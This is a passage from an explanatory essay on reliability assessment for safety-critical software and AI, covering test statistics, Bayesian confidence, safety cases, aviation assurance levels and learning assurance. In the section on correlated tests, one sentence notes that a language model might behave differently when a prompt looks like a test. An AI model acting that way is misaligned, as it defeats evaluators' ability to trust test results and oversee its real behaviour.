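where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour of real use, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the accepted probability of failure during it. With R fixed at a tenth of a second and the same target as before, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years. At one input an hour, the time falls to 31.7 years, and at one a day to 1.32 years. A system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days.

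Reactor protection software can be tested faster than it is used, because a plant may call on it once a year while engineers simulate one emergency after another. Flight control software lacks this advantage because nobody can reduce the number of inputs it has to handle. Butler and Finelli also caution that slow systems tend to do more computing per input, and that someone or something must judge whether each answer was right, which may take far longer than producing it.

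Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives a measured example from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. One processor core could run a control program about a million times a second. Checking each result against a correct answer worked out from a formal specification reduced the speed to 320 tests a second. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests, or about five seconds of running the program alone and four hours with the answers checked.

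Ashmore points out that some programs are small enough to test on every possible input, which removes the need for statistics. For example, a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off switches has 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core computer could test them all within a day. However, a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour would take 4.61 million hours by the same calculation as for other continuous systems, which Ashmore says is "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

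### Eleven billion tasks

AI models are easier to test in bulk than aircraft. A developer can run thousands of identical copies at once without building a new machine for each, so the effective test time per input can be very short. But a popular AI service receives inputs too quickly to be a slow system in Butler and Finelli's sense. The agent that carries out 10 million tasks a day receives about 116 tasks a second, more than ten times the input rate of their flight-control computer. It is easier to test than that computer because its tests can run in parallel and its target failure rate is less strict.

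To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets its target of one wiped database a year, the developer needs 3/(2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, failure-free tests. If each test costs one cent to run and judge, the tests cost $110 million in total. Testing to 99% confidence costs about $170 million, and allowing one failure at 95% confidence costs about the same.

Eleven billion tasks are three years of the service's full traffic. Under the 3/p rule, supporting a limit of one failure a year at 95% confidence takes three years' worth of tasks without a failure, whatever the size of the service. The developer can finish sooner by running more copies. At six minutes a task, finishing in a month would take about 1.5 million copies running day and night.

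A large AI company might be able to pay $110 million, but one cent per task is an optimistic price for six minutes of an agent's work and a reliable judgment of the result. If a person spent one minute checking each task, the checking would take more than 180 million hours, or a year's work for about 90,000 people. The developer would therefore need an automatic judge.

That is feasible for a wiped database. A program can compare the records before and after each task in a test environment, and people can examine the cases it flags. If it raised a false alarm on one safe task in a million, they would have about 11,000 alarms to investigate. A judge for subtle harms, such as plausible but dangerous medical advice, would be much harder to build. The developer would also need to measure how many real failures the judge misses, but a very rare failure provides few real examples to test it on.

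To match the operational profile, the developer could replay past tasks, but a new group of customers may use the agent differently.

AI agents therefore fit Butler and Finelli's exception when failures are easy to recognise and the target is moderate. For the small trial with 1,000 tasks a day, showing that the agent meets the same limit of one wiped database a year takes about 1.1 million tests, which cost $11,000 at a cent each. For the full service, showing that it meets ONR's upper level of 10⁻⁵ a year for a harm that kills 100 or more people would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ tests, which would cost $11 trillion at the same price.

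### Driving without a death

One self-driving car company has now done roughly the amount of testing that once looked impossible. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/p rule the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

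Kalra and Paddock called this a lower bound, because even good self-driving cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. If one death occurred, the same claim would require about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, because precision depends on the number of deaths counted, and this estimate requires 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

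By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. That distance would support the claim that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than human drivers' only if nobody had died. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused about three deaths over the miles Waymo drove. Waymo says it still has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes as a separate category.

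The comparison has other gaps. Waymo combines the miles of many software releases because separating them would leave too few miles for each. The total therefore reflects the company's record more than the safety of the version on the road today. Waymo's crash comparisons cover only surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little or no snow, whereas the national death rate covers all roads and all weather. Waymo prefers local rates because crash risk varies widely from place to place.

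The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out to about three such crashes where 58 were expected, a difference very unlikely to be chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles overall, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. A few million miles provide useful evidence about events this common.

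Deaths have plausibly fallen along with serious injuries, but inferring this from the injury data assumes that the cars' crashes are no more likely to kill than human drivers' crashes of similar severity. Waymo acknowledges the general problem by counting deaths together with serious injuries, because a technology that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would otherwise look safe.

### A hundred thousand women

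Showing that an AI system is slightly better than current practice takes even more evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan.

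The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply few cases, about 82 among 53,043 women with AI and about 93 among 52,872 without.

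Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 cases between two groups with these totals, so a difference of 11 is weak evidence of an improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The trial showed, as intended, that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant improvement.

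Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many participants, because random variation falls only with the square root of the number of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% fall in interval cancers at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 1.2 million women, more than ten times as many as took part in the Swedish trial.

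## Confidence and prior evidence

Assessors usually have evidence about a system besides its test results, such as who built it, how the builders checked the design and how earlier products performed. If, before testing begins, this evidence gives good reason to think the system is reliable, fewer tests may be enough.

An assessor can combine the two kinds of evidence using Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the test results, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior, which is what the assessor should believe after the test.

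### Starting from almost nothing

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a failure-free test can teach an assessor who has almost no prior knowledge. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it runs for t₀ hours without failing with probability exp(−λt₀). They treated every value of λ as equally likely before the test. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior density of t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging over all values of λ gives the chance of another t hours without a failure:

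∫ exp(−λt) × t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When the further operating time t equals the failure-free time already observed, t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only about a one in a thousand chance of running for another million. An assessor must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance that the system will run for another billion without failing.

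Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. They also consider an assessor with real prior beliefs, who wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. In one example, the assessor must already give the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises that chance to 50%. Almost all the final confidence comes from the prior, so the assessor needs good evidence for it.

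A developer's track record is an obvious source of prior evidence. If a development method has produced n products that all met their targets, and the assessor had no opinion of the method beforehand, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and 98 out of 98 are needed to reach 99%. These figures are optimistic because they depend on the new product resembling the old ones and on somebody knowing that the old ones met their targets. If the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, confirming that the old products met it takes billions of hours of operation, which the assessor hoped to avoid by relying on the track record.

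A mathematical proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining tests, track record and proof would let assessors certify only slightly more demanding targets than before.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A complete prior is hard to justify. Few assessors can say how likely a failure rate is to lie between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, but when a test produces few failures or none, the posterior depends heavily on such details. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only part of a prior and assumes the worst about the rest. Zhao and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars:

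1. The assessor makes a limited statement that the evidence can support. In their example, it is 90% confidence that the cars cause at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for American drivers in 2013.
2. The assessor chooses a claim to test, such as that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers.
3. Infinitely many priors agree with the assessor's statement. The method finds the one that gives the claim the least support after the test.
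4. Bayes' rule, applied to that prior, gives the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with the assessor's statement and the test.

For a test without deaths, the least favourable prior contains only two death rates. It puts the 90% at exactly 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, because a car with a lower rate would be even more likely to pass. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

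θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the death rate it refers to and p is the limit in the claim.

Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the cars' favour. Reaching 95% confidence means raising those odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor with prior confidence of only 10% has to raise the odds by a factor of 171 and needs 476 million miles. The 3/p rule requires 275 million, almost the same as an assessor with prior confidence of 50% would need under this method.

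Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the driving required by three quarters. But to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers, the assessor must be 90% sure beforehand that they are a hundred times safer. No amount of driving can show that the rate is below 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the assessor's prior statement doesn't cover lower rates.

A single death also eliminates the reduction in required miles that prior confidence provides. With the same prior confidence, supporting a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile takes about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.88 billion miles with one. Under the least favourable prior after a death, a good car would have a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the cars are not good.

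Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to estimate how likely a system is to handle its next m demands after some successes and failures. Their results show how much the unstated details of a prior matter. An assessor who considers every failure probability equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands to have a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. If the assessor specifies only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges (below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴) and assumes the worst within each, the number rises to 46,861.

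If one demand fails, the two assessors need 9,229 and 52,320 demands in total. For an assessor who divides the failure probabilities into only two ranges, the guaranteed chance of future success after a failure is zero, however many successes follow. This is because, in the worst case, the lower range contains only a perfect system, which the failure rules out, and the upper range contains only a system that nearly always fails.

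### Records that look too good

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for an assessor's doubt about this assumption. Their model has one parameter for the overall probability of failure and another for the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the second is higher than the first, the tests are positively correlated, and both failures and successes tend to come in runs.

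In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000 and wants to support a limit of one in 10,000. The assessor also sees a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case, confidence in the limit rises to about 97.5% after 54,000 failure-free tests, then falls to 79% after 300,000 and to less than 1% after a million.

Confidence falls because even the good system should have failed by then. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, it has only about a one in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. A worse system could easily pass them all if its tests succeed or fail together, perhaps because the inputs are all easy or the checker misses failures. As the perfect record grows, a problem with the tests becomes the more likely explanation. A language model might also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test,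 in which case a perfect score is weak evidence about its behaviour in use.

A few failures can be more reassuring than none, because they show that the tests can make the system fail and that the checker can catch it. If a long run of successes follows, confidence can approach certainty, though this takes many more tests.

Testing can be futile without enough prior confidence. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a protection system has no faults. If the assessor sees a 30% or greater chance that the tests are correlated, the guaranteed confidence in the 10⁻⁴ limit stays at 70% however many tests the system passes, because a perfect system and a faulty one with perfectly correlated tests can produce the same record. If the chance of correlation is 1%, the guaranteed confidence can rise, but never above 98.6%. After a few isolated failures, if the assessor thinks positive correlation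 is at least as likely as the system meeting its engineering goal, the guaranteed confidence is zero whatever happens in later tests.

Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the limit they support on the probability of failure. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 failure-free tests support a limit of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that they are positively correlated, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

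These are worst cases. An assessor can improve on them with evidence that the test inputs were not too easy and that the checkers work correctly. Collecting that evidence may be more useful than running another million tests.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The assessors of the Sizewell B shutdown software faced a related problem. In some of the discussion, people seemed to assume that if experts were reasonably confident in a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, it was safe to treat 10⁻³ as the true figure. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when this reasoning is valid.

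Suppose an assessor believes that the failure probability is at most y, and has a doubt of x that this is true. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the belief is right and 1 if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

If the claimed failure rate y is 10⁻⁴, the doubt x can be no more than about 0.0009 if the total is to stay within 10⁻³. The assessor therefore needs 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴ to treat 10⁻³ as a safe figure. Claiming a lower failure rate hardly reduces the confidence needed, which would still be 99.9% if y were zero. For a figure of 10⁻⁹, the doubt would have to be below one in a billion, which seems unachievable for any argument about a complex system.

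Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if its argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument reports a one in a billion risk of catastrophe, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The x + y − xy bound is the special case in which failure is certain if the argument is flawed.

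A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedical papers are only a loose guide to aircraft or reactor certification, which involves much more checking. But certification would have to be about a million times more reliable than those papers before we could accept a claim of 10⁻⁹ as stated under the bound.

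Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate risks, a mistake in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported as that it is higher. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room for it to be lower and plenty of room for it to be higher. Although every argument might be flawed, they don't consider the situation hopeless, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. The conclusion then loses its support only if both arguments are flawed.

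### When a false claim is not a disaster

The x + y − xy bound assumes that the system is certain to fail if the claim is false, which is usually far too pessimistic. An aircraft that misses its 10⁻⁹ target may still land safely on almost every flight. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) therefore lets the assessor replace that certainty with a ceiling, the highest failure probability they find believable. If the assessor has 99% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁹ and sets the ceiling at 10⁻³, the chance of failure is at most about 10⁻⁵ per demand. That is a thousand times lower than without the ceiling, but still 10,000 times higher than the claim.

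The claimed 10⁻⁹ contributes almost nothing to this bound. If engineers did enough extra work to claim 10⁻¹² with the same confidence, the bound would stay at 10⁻⁵. Halving either the doubt or the ceiling would halve the bound.

Strigini suggests adding backup claims that limit the probability of failure even if the main claim is wrong. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³ per flight. If a separate argument could guarantee that no model is worse than 10⁻⁴, the risk would be at most about 10⁻⁵. Regulators already like to see such additional analysis, although it would be unnecessary if they were certain of the main claim.

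Successful operation also lowers the bound, because it makes the highest failure probabilities implausible. In the 2011 paper, an assessor with 99% confidence in a failure probability of 0.0005 starts with a bound of 0.0105. The bound falls to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands and to 0.000504 after 1,000. It cannot fall below 0.0005 unless the assessor also states some confidence in lower failure probabilities.

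One such statement is a probability of perfection, the chance that the software has no faults. If the same assessor puts this at 90%, the bound after 1,000 failure-free demands is 0.000032, about 16 times lower than without it. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would be more comfortable judging perfection than a tiny failure probability. An expert can point to a simple task, a simple design and a formal verification as reasons to believe the developers got everything right. The expert would find it harder to explain why a program too complex to be perfect should fail only once in a million demands.

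### Doubts add up

A safety case contains many claims, each uncertain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment of a safety case about an AI model's cyber risk. The fragment concerns whether people could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It consists of three claims with evidence and four supporting assumptions. All seven must be true, so 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each.

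Two methods give this figure. One multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the parts are independent (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). The other adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. Adding gives a lower limit on confidence even if the parts are not independent. Confidence is much lower when the evidence is weaker. In an illustration where the three claims have probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and there is also some doubt about the assumptions, multiplying gives 20% confidence in the conclusion and adding gives zero.

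A complete safety case has many more parts. If it has 100, 95% confidence in the whole case allows an average doubt of only 0.05% in each. For a severe harm, 95% may be too low. Reaching the 99.91% in the Sizewell example would require about 99.99% confidence in each of just seven parts. These figures apply to arguments in which every part is essential. A case that supports the same conclusion in several separate ways could tolerate more doubt in each part, since one sound argument would be enough.

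### What could justify confidence in a trained model?

The target for the AI agent discussed earlier is to wipe at most one company's records a year, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per task. Suppose its developer is 99% confident in an argument that the agent easily meets this target, and tests have made a failure rate above 10⁻⁶ per task unbelievable. The bound is then about 10⁻⁸ failures per task, which would allow the agent to wipe about 36 companies' records a year. To bring the bound down to the target, the developer would have to reduce the doubt about the argument from 1% to less than 0.03%.

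Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on the fraction of similar systems that, having passed similar checks, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Frontier AI has no such record, because developers replace each model before it has been in use for long. Even if a developer's last five models had all met the target, the track-record formula would give only 86% confidence that the next one would, and a new model may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

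Engineers can build a bridge to carry more than its expected load, and a successful test with a heavy load is good evidence that it will carry a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this kind of continuity. The same is true of language models, which can answer a hard question correctly and fail on an easier one.

A developer might instead argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. If a model consistently fails at the simpler steps of a cyberattack, it probably can't carry out the whole attack. This is a good reason for prior confidence in a weak model, provided the testers got the best performance out of it. The argument becomes less useful as models improve.

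Expert judgment is another option. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities in a safety case. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since models trained on similar data may overlook the same things.

Developers can't plausibly claim that a large trained model is perfect. Salako and Zhao don't expect perfection even of self-driving software, which has a much narrower job than a general-purpose agent. The claim is more plausible for simple software around the model. For example, Zhao and colleagues' 90% prior confidence could be based on a safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. Likewise, if an agent has no permission to delete backups, and the permission system works, the agent can't permanently wipe a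 company's records. The developer then needs strong evidence that the permission system works, which is much easier to get than strong evidence about the model.

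## Assurance levels that prescribe work

When nobody can measure whether software meets a very strict failure-rate target, most safety-critical industries prescribe work instead. They assign each component an assurance level based on the harm its failure could do, and higher levels require more work.

The best-known levels are in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a company that uses the standard should satisfy every objective for its software's level. A company may instead use another method if EASA accepts that the software will be equally safe.

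### Aviation's five levels

Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers assess the whole aircraft and identify the worst effect a failure of the software could have. That effect determines the software's assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. One objective is to show that the source code traces back to the requirements. The objectives and test requirements in the table come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools. The failure rates are the FAA's limits for each class of effect.

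| Level | Worst effect | FAA limit per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | 5 | No rule for code, but tests must cover every requirement |
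| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 | None |

Independent checking means that people who did not develop an item verify it. Another common count gives 30, 18, 5 and 2 objectives that require it for levels A to D. This count is three lower at every level, which suggests a difference in counting rather than in the standard.

To illustrate the last column, suppose a program may unlock an aircraft's thrust reversers only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the aircraft is on the ground. The program treats the aircraft as on the ground if there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning.

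At level C, one test in which the reversers unlock can be enough to run every statement. Level B also requires a test in which they stay locked, such as one in which the pilot has not pulled the lever. If both tests have weight on the wheels, they will miss a mistake that inverts the check for spinning wheels. At level A, the developer must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests, while testing every combination would take eight. One of the four has spinning wheels with no weight on them, which exposes the mistake.

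Even level A coverage can't reveal missing code. If the programmer forgot about spinning wheels, three tests would fully cover the two conditions that remain. A test based on the requirements would find the omission only if the requirements mention spinning wheels.

The acceptable failure rate falls a hundredfold at each step from D to A, while the number of objectives rises by 36, then 7, then 2. Above level C, the number of independently checked objectives rises more than the total, from 8 at level C to 21 at B and 33 at A. Some objectives take more work than others, but the counts do not appear to have been calculated from failure rates.

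DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes the standard's explanation that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that a severe effect calls for both a low failure rate in the hardware and rigorous development of the software. Level A and 10⁻⁹ share a row in the table because both apply to catastrophic effects, but nobody has shown that level A work produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

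### Levels in other industries

Unlike DO-178C, IEC 61508 connects its safety integrity levels (SILs) to failure rates. Engineers choose a level according to how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. For hardware, they calculate whether the function meets the level's limit. For software, the standard lists techniques and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. It highly recommends tests that run every statement from SIL 2 upwards, tests of every branch from SIL 3, and condition-by-condition tests at SIL 4. In effect, it treats software developed with the SIL 3 techniques as good enough for a function that must fail less than once in 10 million hours, an inference that DO-178C does not make.

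Lohn describes how engineers in the car industry set levels by rating severity, how often a dangerous situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. Only the worst rating on all three leads to the highest level.

The 2015 version of IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, has three classes. Software is in class A if it can't create an unacceptable risk, class B if its failure could lead to injury but not serious injury or death, and class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury. Manufacturers must document requirements for software in every class. For class B they must also design an architecture and verify each unit of the program, and for class C they must also write a detailed design for each unit.

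When manufacturers choose a class, they must assume that the software will fail. They can justify a lower class only with protection outside the software, such as a mechanical valve that limits the dose from an infusion pump. They therefore do not have to guess a failure rate for the software, but they can also complete all the class C work without learning how often it will fail.

### From work to reliability

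Anyone who uses a level as evidence that software meets a target failure rate relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The prescribed work removes systematic faults.
2. The additional work at higher levels removes more of them.
3. The faults that remain cause failures no more often than the target for that level allows.

Aviation's safety record supports the claim that the work removes faults. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has been caused by a failure of verification. If their observation covers a billion flight hours, which the world's airliners fly in roughly 10 to 20 years, the 3/p rule would limit the rate of such accidents to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour with 95% confidence. This very low limit would apply to all the software on an aircraft together.

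But this is a rate of accidents, and pilots and backup systems prevent many software failures from becoming accidents. The figure is also an average over software that has mostly been in service for years, so it applies to a new program only if that program resembles the old ones. And it doesn't show how much the 71 objectives contributed, because the same companies also employ experienced engineers and reuse designs that have worked before.

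Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents that did happen to flawed requirements, which suggests a gap in the levels. DO-178C starts from the requirements for the aircraft system, and a separate standard governs how engineers write them. A developer could therefore meet all 71 objectives with a program that correctly implements a dangerous requirement. If verification already catches nearly all the mistakes it can, further hazard analysis probably improves safety more than moving a component from level B to level A.

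There is less evidence that higher levels leave fewer faults. In *Air Vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, German and Mooney (2001) found no discernible difference between code developed to levels A and B for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, although only level A required condition-by-condition tests.

Data from one aircraft can't settle the question. Levels A and B also share so many objectives that any difference in faults may be too small to detect. Comparing levels B and D would be a better test because the required work differs much more. But companies may give their most critical software to their best engineers or keep its design simpler, so fewer faults at a higher level would not prove that the additional objectives were the cause.

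The step from faults to a failure rate is the weakest. Many of the faults in Littlewood's IBM data would each show up about once in 5,000 years of running, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. A single fault this rare would still exceed aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour more than twentyfold if its effect were catastrophic. Software that meets this limit must therefore contain almost no dangerous faults.

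Careful development is a plausible reason to believe that a fairly simple program has no dangerous faults, and Bishop and colleagues think experts can make this kind of judgment. But it is little guide to how often the program would fail if the developers had missed one. An assurance level is therefore better evidence about the chance of a dangerous fault than about the rate of failure.

### When behaviour comes from data

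DO-178C depends on traceability. Rapita Systems describes a chain from each system requirement through high-level and then low-level software requirements to source code. The developer must also follow the chain upwards to show that every piece of code fulfils a requirement. Tests must cover the requirements and the structure of the code, so that the developer can find and remove code that serves no purpose.

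A neural network breaks this chain. A developer can require the network to recognise a No Entry sign and can test whether it does. But the network's behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training, and nobody can identify which weights fulfil that requirement. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every input exercises every neuron to some degree.

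Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, explains why good development practice provides less assurance for machine learning. In conventional development, each stage gives engineers a chance to find mistakes from the previous one. With a trained model, the data take the place of a detailed specification, and engineers struggle to show that the data match what they intended. To fix an error, they usually have to change the data or the model and retrain, which can change the answers to every input, including those the model previously got right.

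For a computer-based safety system, ONR expects evidence of excellent development practice and an independent assessment of the product. Adelard sees problems with both. Developers of machine learning have no settled good practice to follow, and whatever a standard recommends may soon be out of date. Independent assessors can still prove that the program running a model won't crash, but they can often do little except testing to check what the model has learned. Adelard thinks that in many cases no amount of testing is likely to give the confidence that assessors expect with conventional software.

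A trained model's failures are systematic in principle, because a fixed model normally gives the same answer to the same input. But Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random, since engineers can't describe in advance which inputs will cause them. This undermines the premise that the prescribed work removes systematic faults, because engineers struggle to find these faults or to remove them without creating others.

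### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement for the missing evidence is called learning assurance. It covers the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen before. Going by Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, the two approaches compare roughly as follows:

| Conventional software | Learning assurance |
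|---|---|
| Trace requirements to code | Trace each model to its data and training run |
| Review the design and code | Check that the data are accurate, complete, correctly labelled and typical of real use |
| Test against requirements and measure code coverage | Test performance on separate data, including noisy inputs and unusual conditions |
| At level A, check that the compiled program matches the source code | Show that the model still works as well on the aircraft's computer |
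| No equivalent | Set a numerical bound on the model's errors on new inputs |

The numerical bound departs from DO-178C by requiring developers to quantify how often the software will be wrong. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a two-year research project on ways to establish such bounds and to show that data are representative and models are robust.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been working on an industry standard since 2019. The standard, to be known as both ED-324 and ARP6983, also relies on learning assurance and sets objectives according to how severe a failure would be. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use. Developers cannot apply the draft to a component that needs level A or B.

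The committee has had difficulty agreeing. The first SAE ballot, in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

Meanwhile, EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and had not responded to the public comments by September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would at first accept no machine learning at levels A and B. In June 2026 the agency extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to systems that may operate with no person present.

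The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. One is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots. Because the pilots make the decision, the network needs only level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including descriptions of the training data and test results. The FAA did not relax any requirements on the grounds that the network was only part of a larger program.

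The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants figures for the model's expected error, the confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA accepts evidence about the development process for conventional software because nobody can measure the failure rate, but it trusts the process less for machine learning, so it is asking for measurements again.

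### A failure rate for a learned component

Pai proposes a way to give a learned component its own target, which he calls a quantitative safety objective. For a trained model that no longer changes, he defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ w(x) P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model answers x incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly. The equation expresses Littlewood's argument about the operational profile.

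Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The pilots are also looking out for signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor effect, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier analysis of the system's possible failures allowed the neural network to cause a missed warning on 4 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. A developer could use the 3/p rule to support that figure at 95% confidence with 15,000 encounters and no missed signs.

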